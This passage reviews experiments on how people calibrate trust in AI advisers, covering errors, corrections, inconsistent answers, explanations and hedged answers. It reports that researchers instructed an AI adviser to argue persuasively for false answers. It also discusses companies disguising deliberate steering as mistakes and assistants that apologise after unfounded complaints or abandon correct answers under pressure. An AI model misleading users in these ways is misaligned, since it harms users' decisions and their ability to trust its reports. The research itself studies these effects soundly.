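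Even with feedback, people did not adjust enough. A user who starts with no opinion and then sees an adviser fail four times should put its chance of being right at 1 in 6 (17%). On a two-choice question, its advice is then a good reason to pick the other answer. In experiment 1, 61% of participants adopted the adviser's answer, although they seemed to realise that the adviser was poor. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

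After four successes out of four, the same calculation gives the always-right adviser an 83% chance of being right. Participants' own judgement was much less reliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Those who deferred to this adviser in experiment 3 acted sensibly on what they knew. But trust that fits a system's record does not protect users from its first mistake, and these participants gave up a right answer because the researchers had made the fifth piece of advice false.

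Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it rather than gain it. In experiment 2, for example, advisers with no confirmed successes were about as persuasive as the always-right adviser in experiment 1. Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well, because the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of people who had feedback and only 38% of those who did not. Confirmed successes may add to trust when users would have to give up a firm view of their own.

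### Noticing an error is not always enough

Users resisted many of the adviser's errors even without feedback. In experiment 3, when participants in the conversations without feedback disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had heard four false answers were then just as ready to follow the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

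The arguments themselves seem to have helped people recognise false answers, since participants who saw only a one-line hint were no better at resisting false answers than true ones. People were also better at spotting bad advice when they were confident in their own answer, and so felt less need of advice. Across the four experiments, the AI adviser's advantage from arguing for the truth was only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their answer, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

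*AI hallucinations in tourism* reports similar evidence from an experiment in which 1,004 people judged AI-generated travel itineraries, some of which contained invented details. The invented details made the itineraries seem less accurate, and lower perceived accuracy was associated with lower ratings of usefulness and trustworthiness and a weaker intention to follow the itinerary. The invented details had no significant effect on intention apart from their effect through these ratings. This is what one would expect if errors do harm only when readers recognise them. However, the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not separately vary how accurate, useful or trustworthy the itinerary seemed.

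An error therefore reduces trust in a system only if the user detects it, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments a private doubt was not enough to change later behaviour. But the experiments make detection look simpler than it is in ordinary use. The feedback was immediate and came with the researchers' authority, whereas a real user might have only a contradictory website or a sceptical friend. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The adviser had also been instructed to argue for false answers, and unintentional mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise.

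### Do people judge human advisers differently?

Experiment 4 tested whether people treat an AI's record differently from a person's. Jones and colleagues paired participants recruited online. One of each pair played the adviser, under the same instructions as the AI, and the other was told only that they would be talking to "an advisor". Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often on the first question, before either adviser had a record.

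A good record also made more difference to how persuasive the AI was than to how persuasive a human adviser was. An AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people on the fifth question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors therefore reduced the AI's influence more, as research on algorithm aversion would predict, but an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong.

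The human advisers were not experts, which probably explains much of the gap. They had to defend answers they often knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. If feedback showed that a human adviser had been right, her explanation might still have made her seem lucky. The comparison is weak evidence of how people would weigh a chatbot against a doctor or an accountant. It is also weak evidence of how people respond to advice they *believe* is human, since 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

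Han and Ko's second experiment compared AI with professional advisers, but only by changing the label on the advice. In it, 294 South Korean investors went through three rounds of imaginary financial advice, attributed to either a human expert or an AI. In the second round, the advice turned out badly for about two-thirds of them, who saw a message that their fund had lost money. The researchers estimate that this lowered trust in the adviser by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between human and AI advisers. This result does not support Han and Ko's description of trust in AI as especially sensitive to error.

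In Dietvorst and colleagues' work, people could compare forecasts; in Jones and colleagues', they read live arguments; and in Han and Ko's, they read the same text under different labels. If people are harsher on machines, the label alone does not seem to explain it.

### Explaining an error

Once a user knows about an error, the system or its maker can admit it, apologise for it, explain it, deny it, correct it or stay silent. Han and Ko's second experiment compared explanation with silence. After the bad result in the second round, half of the affected participants read an explanation of what had gone wrong. It mentioned a decline in the biotechnology sector, the effect of global interest rates and the danger of concentrating investments, and recommended diversification. Everyone then completed a third round with no further error.

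Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, based on a significant difference between the two groups in how trust changed over the three rounds. The averages do not fit that conclusion.

| | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The two groups that saw an error differed in trust by 0.05 of a point at the start and 0.02 at the end, so the difference in how their trust changed must come mainly from the second round. According to the paper, participants rated their trust in that round before any of them read the explanation. If so, the explanation cannot have caused the difference. By the end, people who received no explanation trusted the adviser about as much as those who received one.

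The experiment does show that trust can recover quickly from a single error. After one more round, trust in both groups was higher than at the start, although the increase in the group without an explanation fell just short of significance. Trust also rose among people who had seen no error, perhaps because everyone was getting used to the format. The recovery does not necessarily mean that trust was well calibrated. One bad recommendation in three is a poor record for a financial adviser, although three rounds are too few to say much about the adviser's quality.

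People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more afterwards, though the effect was small. All the decisions were hypothetical, and people whose own savings had shrunk might have been less forgiving.

The explanation may also have made so little difference because it dealt largely with why the fund had lost money, and much less with why the adviser had failed to foresee the loss. Han and Ko's review suggests that a good explanation after an error gives its cause and also says where the system's limits lie. Users who learn that an assistant is weak on biotechnology funds, for example, can check its advice about those and rely on it elsewhere. Learning that interest rates rose gives them an excuse for the last failure but doesn't help them predict another. Han and Ko asked only about trust and intended reliance overall, so they could not have found out whether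 people relied on the adviser more selectively.

Explanations may also be less effective after serious errors. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment with a social robot in which attempts to repair trust, including explanations, largely failed when the robot's error had serious consequences. In their own study, many participants said they would trust the image classifier only if a person checked its labels. This fits a later finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Giving users control over the output may be a better response to an error than explaining it, because control limits the harm the next error can do.

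### Admitting and correcting errors

An admission of error may reassure the user that the system or its maker is honest. If she had not already noticed the error, the admission also gives her new information about the system's accuracy, which is the feedback that participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed to adjust their trust.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and the user notices only 3 of the errors. If she started with no opinion, she should now estimate its success rate at 98/102, or 96%. If the assistant then points out 5 of the 7 errors she missed, her estimate should fall to 93/102, or 91%, much closer to the true rate of 90%.

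The corrections also give her better reason to rely on the remaining answers. Before the corrections, she still believed 97 answers, of which 90 (93%) were right. Afterwards she believes 92, of which the same 90 (98%) are right. Her opinion of the assistant's ability should therefore fall while her confidence in its uncorrected answers rises. A survey that measured only her overall trust in the assistant might record the fall and make a useful feature look like a mistake. In the short term, a company that cares about such ratings does better not to disclose errors that nobody has noticed.

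Jones and colleagues' transcripts offer some evidence that users are less likely to accept an AI's error if the AI admits it. In 4% of conversations, the AI adviser abandoned the answer that the researchers had told it to defend, and nearly all of these answers were false. When it did so, only 8% of the participants who had disagreed with it adopted the assigned answer, compared with 71% when it held firm. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between participants, because the adviser may have been more likely to give way to people who argued well. The researchers did not test whether participants who saw the adviser give way trusted it more or less in later conversations.

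Corrections and apologies, like explanations, inform the user only if they track the assistant's actual errors. If a chatbot apologises after every complaint, including unfounded ones, users can't tell from an apology whether it made a mistake. The apology may still reassure some users, which would raise their trust without making it better calibrated. Experiments on assistants that abandon correct answers under pressure belong with those on inconsistent answers.

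### Failures of ability and failures of honesty

Research on trust between people suggests that the right response to a failure depends on whether it seems to reveal a lack of competence or a lack of integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials. An apology repaired trust better when the accusation concerned someone's competence, while a denial worked better when it concerned their integrity. One reason may be that admitting a lie does more damage than admitting a mistake. People accept that a competent person can have a bad day and learn from it, but they tend to think that only a dishonest person would lie.

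Denial is still not a good policy for a dishonest company. In the same research, denial worked better than an apology when later evidence pointed to innocence, but worse when it pointed to guilt. A false denial that succeeds leaves people trusting a company that doesn't deserve it. If the goal is for trust to match trustworthiness, the best response to a well-founded accusation of dishonesty is to admit it, even if trust falls and stays low.

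Han and Ko apply a similar distinction to AI. They treat an algorithm's errors as usually failures of competence, which call for an explanation of the cause and some sign that the system will improve. They note that failures of integrity need a different approach. Their experiment tested only a failure of competence and did not compare apology or denial with any other response, so it does not show whether the findings about people also apply to a chatbot, or to a company speaking on a chatbot's behalf.

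Another difficulty in applying those findings is that users may not know which kind of failure they have seen. After experiment 1, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Participants rated the two explanations about equally likely for the adviser that was always wrong, with averages of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had in fact instructed this adviser to argue for false answers, and it could have answered the questions correctly.

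A company whose assistant had steered users on purpose could exploit this uncertainty by calling the steering a mistake and apologising. Users would find little in the conversation to show that it was deliberate. Suspicious users also cannot easily confirm an honest company's claim that an error was accidental. In both cases, users need evidence from outside the conversation. Freel and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs that record a system's outputs in order, along with its errors and corrections, so that auditors can check what happened. These logs could help expose a false denial of deliberate steering or support a true one, but they would not always show why the system produced a particular answer.

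## Experiments on inconsistent answers

Whether it makes sense to trust an AI system less because it is inconsistent depends on what varies. If the system contradicts itself within a single answer, at least one of its statements must be false, and a careful reader can sometimes notice the problem without knowing the subject. If it gives opposite answers to a repeated question, they can't both be right, but a user who asks only once never sees the conflict. Changes in tone or format between answers, such as a switch from bullet points to long paragraphs, usually have nothing to do with accuracy.

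### How people react when they notice

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a think-aloud study. Sixteen people said what they were thinking as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send unlimited messages and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

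ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. In the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants were no more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones, with average ratings of 5.97 and 6.15 out of 7.

Noticing an inconsistency could break this pattern. One participant had to find out whether Tesla unveiled its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, which reversed the answer because Dropbox was founded in 2007. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and got the question right. Another participant complained that ChatGPT "doesn't answer these simple questions consistently" and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

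Asking more questions did not help much by itself. In the second half of each session, participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

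### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 US adults, who each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses beforehand using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with three links to sources. The explanations gave details that supported the answer, not an account of how the model arrived at it. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, and the researchers didn't tell them which answers were right.

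The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last row, calculated from the first two, shows how often participants were right.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

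Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also raised agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Sources raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Kim and colleagues do not report the increase from sources for right answers as significant on its own, but sources had significantly different effects on right and wrong answers. Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

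The best way to present answers depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants did best with sources alone. If agreement stayed at the levels in the table, users would do better with both sources and an explanation once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Above about 75%, an explanation alone would also beat sources alone. A design that reduces overreliance can therefore lead users of a fairly accurate assistant to make more errors, because they also reject more right answers.

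189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no links. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there, so broken or invented links could raise trust without giving users any way to check the answer.

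### An answer that contradicts itself

One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at over 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about South America. One participant began a follow-up question with "213 isn't two thirds of 430."

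Two other explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. One claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The other claimed that every mammal except the platypus gives birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

Participants still agreed 69.7% of the time with the three wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. They agreed 83.3% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation did not contradict itself, and about 73% of the time on average when a wrong answer had no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the credibility that an explanation adds.

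This evidence is weaker than the results on explanations and sources because Kim and colleagues did not randomise the contradictions. They occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, and participants may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. None of the right explanations contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether people would also abandon a right answer whose explanation contradicted itself.

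A later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), filled both gaps. The researchers gave the same kind of task to 604 people who used language models occasionally or not at all. This time they prepared four versions of Theta's response to each question, so that right and wrong answers each came with and without a contradiction. Participants agreed with Theta an estimated 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was not. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that contradictions reduce reliance.

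Participants' accuracy, however, was 45% in both cases. On a two-choice question, agreeing less with Theta raises accuracy when its answer is wrong and lowers accuracy when its answer is right. Half of Theta's answers were right, so if agreement fell by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, the gains and losses would cancel out.

Participants could not have done better by distrusting contradictions more, because the researchers had made them equally common in right and wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' materials, all three contradictions were in wrong answers, so readers would have been right to reject any answer that contradicted itself. Contradictions are more useful as a warning the more often they appear in wrong answers than in right ones. They may well be more common in wrong answers in ordinary use, since a model can produce a false conclusion alongside true details that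 conflict with it. But three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Kim and colleagues had obtained the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, which may have made contradictions more likely.

Contradictions also differ in whether the reader can resolve them. The wrong Brazil answer includes the figures needed to correct it. In Chen and colleagues' contradictory version of the right answer, Theta answers no, then adds that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, and gives no figures to check this against. A reader can see that the statements conflict but can't tell which to believe.

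It is sensible to investigate a contradiction. Chen and colleagues' participants spent about 77 seconds on questions with a contradictory response, compared with 57 seconds on the others, and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43% against 22%). Theta never replied to the follow-up questions, so the experiment may understate how much a contradiction can help. In the earlier study, the participant with the Tesla question reached the right answer only by continuing the conversation.

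What people have heard about AI may affect how strongly they react to inconsistent answers. Before the task, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines. Their agreement fell from 87% when responses were consistent to 57% when they were contradictory, a larger drop than among people who saw no video. Videos that presented the models as tools or companions had no clear effect on the drop, and no video changed how much people relied on Theta overall.

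### Different answers to the same question

A contradiction between two answers is harder to notice than one within a single answer, because the user has to ask again to see it. To measure how often ChatGPT's answers vary, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked it ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. According to SciTechDaily, the results from GPT-5 mini in 2025 were consistent for about 73% of the hypotheses. Cicek says in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that in several cases ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

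The 73% figure may understate how consistent ChatGPT's answers were. According to the paper's abstract, more than a quarter of the cases had at least one *wrong* answer in ten, which would include any hypothesis that ChatGPT got wrong every time. If both figures come from the same count, 73% is the share that ChatGPT always got right, and the share with ten identical answers was higher. The test also used a small model from 2025 and a hard task, so it is a poor guide to how often a current system changes its answer to an everyday question. More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents in 2026 and found only small gains in reliability.

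In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues reported an early experiment on how people respond to such variation. They first collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT in September 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and compared the answers in each pair. Most often, the second answer only paraphrased the first. In other pairs, the answers differed in how many details they gave, which ones they included or how fully they explained them. In the most serious cases, the main answers conflicted.

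The researchers then asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving a first answer, participants read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany. People whose passages disagreed rated the AI's capacity slightly lower, by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations, and one wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer."

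Disagreement between passages also made people less willing to give up their own answer, and seems to have kept some from switching to a wrong one. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and then read only passages naming Germany, 18 switched to Germany. Of the 16 who started with the right answer and read two passages naming Germany and one naming the United Kingdom, 11 switched.

Disagreement between passages also seems to have kept some people from correcting a wrong answer. Of the 38 people who had started with a wrong answer and then read only correct passages, 36 switched to the correct answer. When one of three passages disagreed, 27 of 38 did. Whether the passages mostly supported the right or the wrong answer, about 95% of people followed them when they were unanimous and about 70% when they split two to one. The groups were small, but the results fit Chen and colleagues'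 finding that inconsistency makes people more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that disagreement between passages improved comprehension, measured by how many of three questions about the topic participants answered correctly. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right. It was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Participants' comments may explain the difference. Some said that the disagreement made them stop and think, but with three passages it was easy to go with the majority instead. One participant wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

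### When variety looks like knowledge

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave each of 19 people one of four questions. Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten in which colours marked similar sentences. The number of answers had no significant effect on how much people trusted the model, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also varied how many answers people saw rather than whether the answers agreed, and the answers to some questions largely agreed.

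The interviews are more informative because people interpreted the same kind of variation in opposite ways. A participant who had worked on a logic puzzle said the different answers suggested that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the different answers showed how knowledgeable the model was because they contained more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the model more when it gave several answers because they always included something to approve of.

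People may therefore lose trust mainly when they expect a single right answer, as with a puzzle. Ten different suggestions for a healthier working week can all be good advice. But a user who mistakes variety for breadth may trust a model more because it makes things up, as the light-bulb case shows. Only four or five people answered each question, so these are only possible explanations.

### Changes of tone and format

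There is less evidence on changes of style. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, asked 31 graduate students at Purdue University to answer 16 verbal reasoning questions with help from a chatbot. The students did not know that researchers were sending the chatbot's replies from a script. Each student saw replies in four styles: short bullet points with ticks and crosses, answers of four or five paragraphs, replies that listed the least relevant points first, and vague replies that gave no definite answer.

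Students who said they had noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). Neither measure was significantly correlated with how many questions they got right. Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that varying style can erode trust without affecting performance.

The study cannot show that variation caused any loss of trust, because it had no comparison group whose chatbot kept to one style. The main correlation is also partly built into the questions. One question was, "Did inconsistencies in the AI's responses affect your trust in the information provided?", and a student who had noticed none would naturally answer "none at all". On average, students reported noticing little inconsistency, at 1.97 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

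The study also doesn't rule out an effect on performance. It had only 31 participants, so the correlation of 0.07 between noticed inconsistency and accuracy is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4. The four styles also differed in helpfulness, since a vague reply with no definite answer is less helpful. When students picked out what had affected their understanding, 86% chose unstructured replies, 72% ambiguous ones and 48% inconsistent ones. Some of the apparent reaction to inconsistency may therefore have been a reaction to bad replies.

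If changes of format lower trust, the loss will often be unwarranted, because the same facts can appear in a list or a paragraph. But a sudden change of style can be the only visible sign that a company has replaced the model, and then it is reasonable for users to rely less on their past experience.

### Wrong every time

Users find it harder to catch an error that a system makes every time than one it makes only sometimes. The assistant described earlier, which gets nine in ten yes-or-no questions right and makes its errors independently, contradicts itself on 18 of every 100 questions asked twice. On the other 82, its two answers agree and are right about 99% of the time, so asking twice is a useful check.

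An equally accurate assistant might instead get the same ten of the 100 questions wrong every time. Its two answers to each question would always match but would still be right only 90% of the time, so asking twice would give the user no new information. She can't tell from one pair of matching answers which kind of assistant she is using. If she wrongly assumes that the errors are independent, she will be 99% sure of answers that have only a 90% chance of being right.

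People seem to treat repetition as proof that an answer is correct. One participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another took ten matching responses as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. The answers were correct in both cases, but the participants would have reasoned the same way about consistent wrong answers.

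Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own logic puzzle, which asks who has an elder brother, is an example. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, because Keira's brother is younger than she is. Yet in a set of ten GPT-4 answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira.

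If GPT-4 wrongly named Keira on 80% of attempts, a user who asked nine times and took the majority answer would get the wrong name 98% of the time. Making the model more consistent could have a similar effect. At a temperature of zero, it would probably have named Keira nearly every time, and users would have lost the occasional right answer that might have made them suspicious. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and this puzzle is too simple to test current models, but the same problem arises whenever a model's most likely answer is wrong.

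Cicek and colleagues' results also point to errors of this kind. In 2025, ChatGPT usually called hypotheses true when research had not supported them, and it judged only 16.4% of these correctly. Someone who repeated a question about one of them would often have received the same wrong answer.

Users can plan around a persistent error only if they learn about it from another source. Jones and colleagues found that people who get no feedback follow an adviser that is always wrong about as readily as one that is always right. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions in an answer. That might help with the Brazil question, but it would miss false answers with coherent explanations, which were the more common and more persuasive kind in their experiment.

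Sources can help with both kinds because they provide evidence that the model did not generate. In the think-aloud study, participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in seven of those they had checked sources. One of them was working out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT had used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake. However, in four of the 30 cases in which participants looked at sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

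## Experiments on explanations, stated uncertainty and visible reasoning

A company can make an AI system more transparent by explaining its answers, stating how sure it is of them, or showing the steps that led to them. Theory predicts that accurate information raises some people's trust and lowers others'. If so, an experiment that measures only average trust may find no effect. A well-known test of transparency in an online course would have found no effect for this reason if it had not accounted for what students expected.

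### Disappointed students and a grading algorithm

Students on the course marked each other's essays, and software combined the marks into a grade after correcting for harsh, lenient and inaccurate markers. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) randomly gave 103 of these students one of three messages with their grade. The shortest message said in one sentence that this was the grade they had received from their peers, without mentioning the correction. A longer one explained that the software had adjusted for markers' bias and accuracy, and named the statistical method. The longest also included the original marks and showed how the software had adjusted them.

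Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. Because the students had also graded their own essays, Kizilcec could identify students whose grade was more than 2 points below the one they had given themselves.

| Message | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
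|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Explanation of the method | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Explanation and the marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among students who saw only the short message, the disappointed ones scored 1.16 points lower on trust than the rest. Students who read the explanation of the method showed no such gap, but those who also saw the marks did. Across all students, the message made no reliable difference to trust (p = 0.42).

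Kizilcec concludes that explaining the grading procedure restored trust among students whose grades were lower than they expected, and made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. The averages only partly fit this conclusion. Compared with the short message, trust with the explanation was 0.70 points higher among disappointed students but 0.48 points lower among the others, and both differences narrowed the gap between the two groups. The 0.48-point difference may be due to chance, since only 34 people saw the short message. Disappointment was also not randomly assigned, and students who overrate their own essays may differ from the rest in other ways.

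Why the longest message did worse is less clear. Students rated their understanding lower after it than after the explanation alone, so the extra figures may have confused them. The figures may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result, or some students may have seen that the adjustment had cost them marks and decided, perhaps rightly, that it was unfair. Disappointed students reported the most trust after a message that presented the software as fair but offered no way to check, and the least after the one that included evidence. Kizilcec had no independent measure of what each essay deserved, so the experiment cannot show which message left students with the best calibrated trust.

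### Do explanations help people decide?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

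In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a fictional chatbot produced much the same pattern.

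More recent evidence suggests that these results were typical. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that explain the outputs of models too complex to read directly. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them.

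Even that estimate may be too high, because the gain was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no reliable difference between kinds of explanation, such as those that list the factors behind a prediction and those that show similar cases. AI advice with explanations beat no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

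Explanations may raise trust more than they raise accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. In an experiment with two equal groups, that would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies and the correlation may partly reflect satisfied users rating everything highly. Most of the systems were not generative, so the figure may not apply to chatbots.

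Explanations may raise trust partly because they make people feel they understand the system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of adding explanations written by a language model to diagrams of how an AI system had reached its decisions. The text raised trust ratings by an estimated 0.255, of which people's ratings of their own understanding statistically accounted for 0.239. But people can feel they understand something when they don't, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might produce that feeling just as well. The statistics alone also cannot prove that the feeling came before the trust.

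*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that people treat an explanation as "a general signal of competence" and don't evaluate its content. In one example, from neuroradiology, detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

A brief rationale may not have even this effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users a page with an embedded AI assistant that summarised a post and, in some versions, also checked its facts and tagged its topics. Half the versions included a brief rationale in a panel headed "Why this analysis". The panel had no reliable effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed, or on ratings of its ability, integrity or benevolence. However, participants judged the assistant from a single prepared page, and people who depend on one for something important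 might read its reasons more closely.

Explanations can also lower trust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective review of experiments in economics and related fields, describes a study of a system that classified film reviews. Highlighting the keywords the system had used, or displaying its confidence, could reduce trust when its logic looked strange to people. Odd-looking cues can still predict well, in which case people do worse by ignoring them. But distrust is justified if the system treats a director's name as proof that a review is favourable.

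Irlenbusch argues that users need to know when a system does better or worse than the alternatives, as well as how it works. In forecasting experiments, people became less averse to an algorithm as they received feedback on how its performance compared with their own. But explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Irlenbusch suggests that some of this resistance comes from overconfidence or a wish to stay in control. More information about the algorithm would not remove either, and in another experiment in the review, even feedback on performance rarely removed the wish for control.

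### Saying "I'm not sure"

A hedge warns the user that an answer may be wrong, which an explanation usually doesn't do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, although hedging did not eliminate overreliance. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

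Lower trust therefore went with better decisions, but this depends on which answers the assistant hedges on. Take the earlier assistant that fails at random on 20 of 100 tasks, whose user did best by checking every answer, which took 100 minutes. Suppose it now hedges on 30 answers, 15 of which are wrong. Only 5 of the other 70 are wrong, so she should check only the hedged answers. That takes 30 minutes at 1 minute per check, and the 5 errors she misses waste 10 minutes each, so she loses 80 minutes in total.

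If the assistant placed its 30 hedges at random, they would cover only about 6 of the 20 errors. A user who trusted the hedges and checked only those answers would lose about 170 minutes, and would be better off ignoring the hedges and checking every answer.

Language models often have some information about which of their answers are likely to be right, but users do not necessarily receive it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence, based on the probabilities they assign to answers, with people's estimates of whether the answers were correct. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's, and a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

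People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's internal confidence. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may describe their own confidence better. But the effect of length comes from how readers judge explanations, and there is no obvious reason a better model would remove it.

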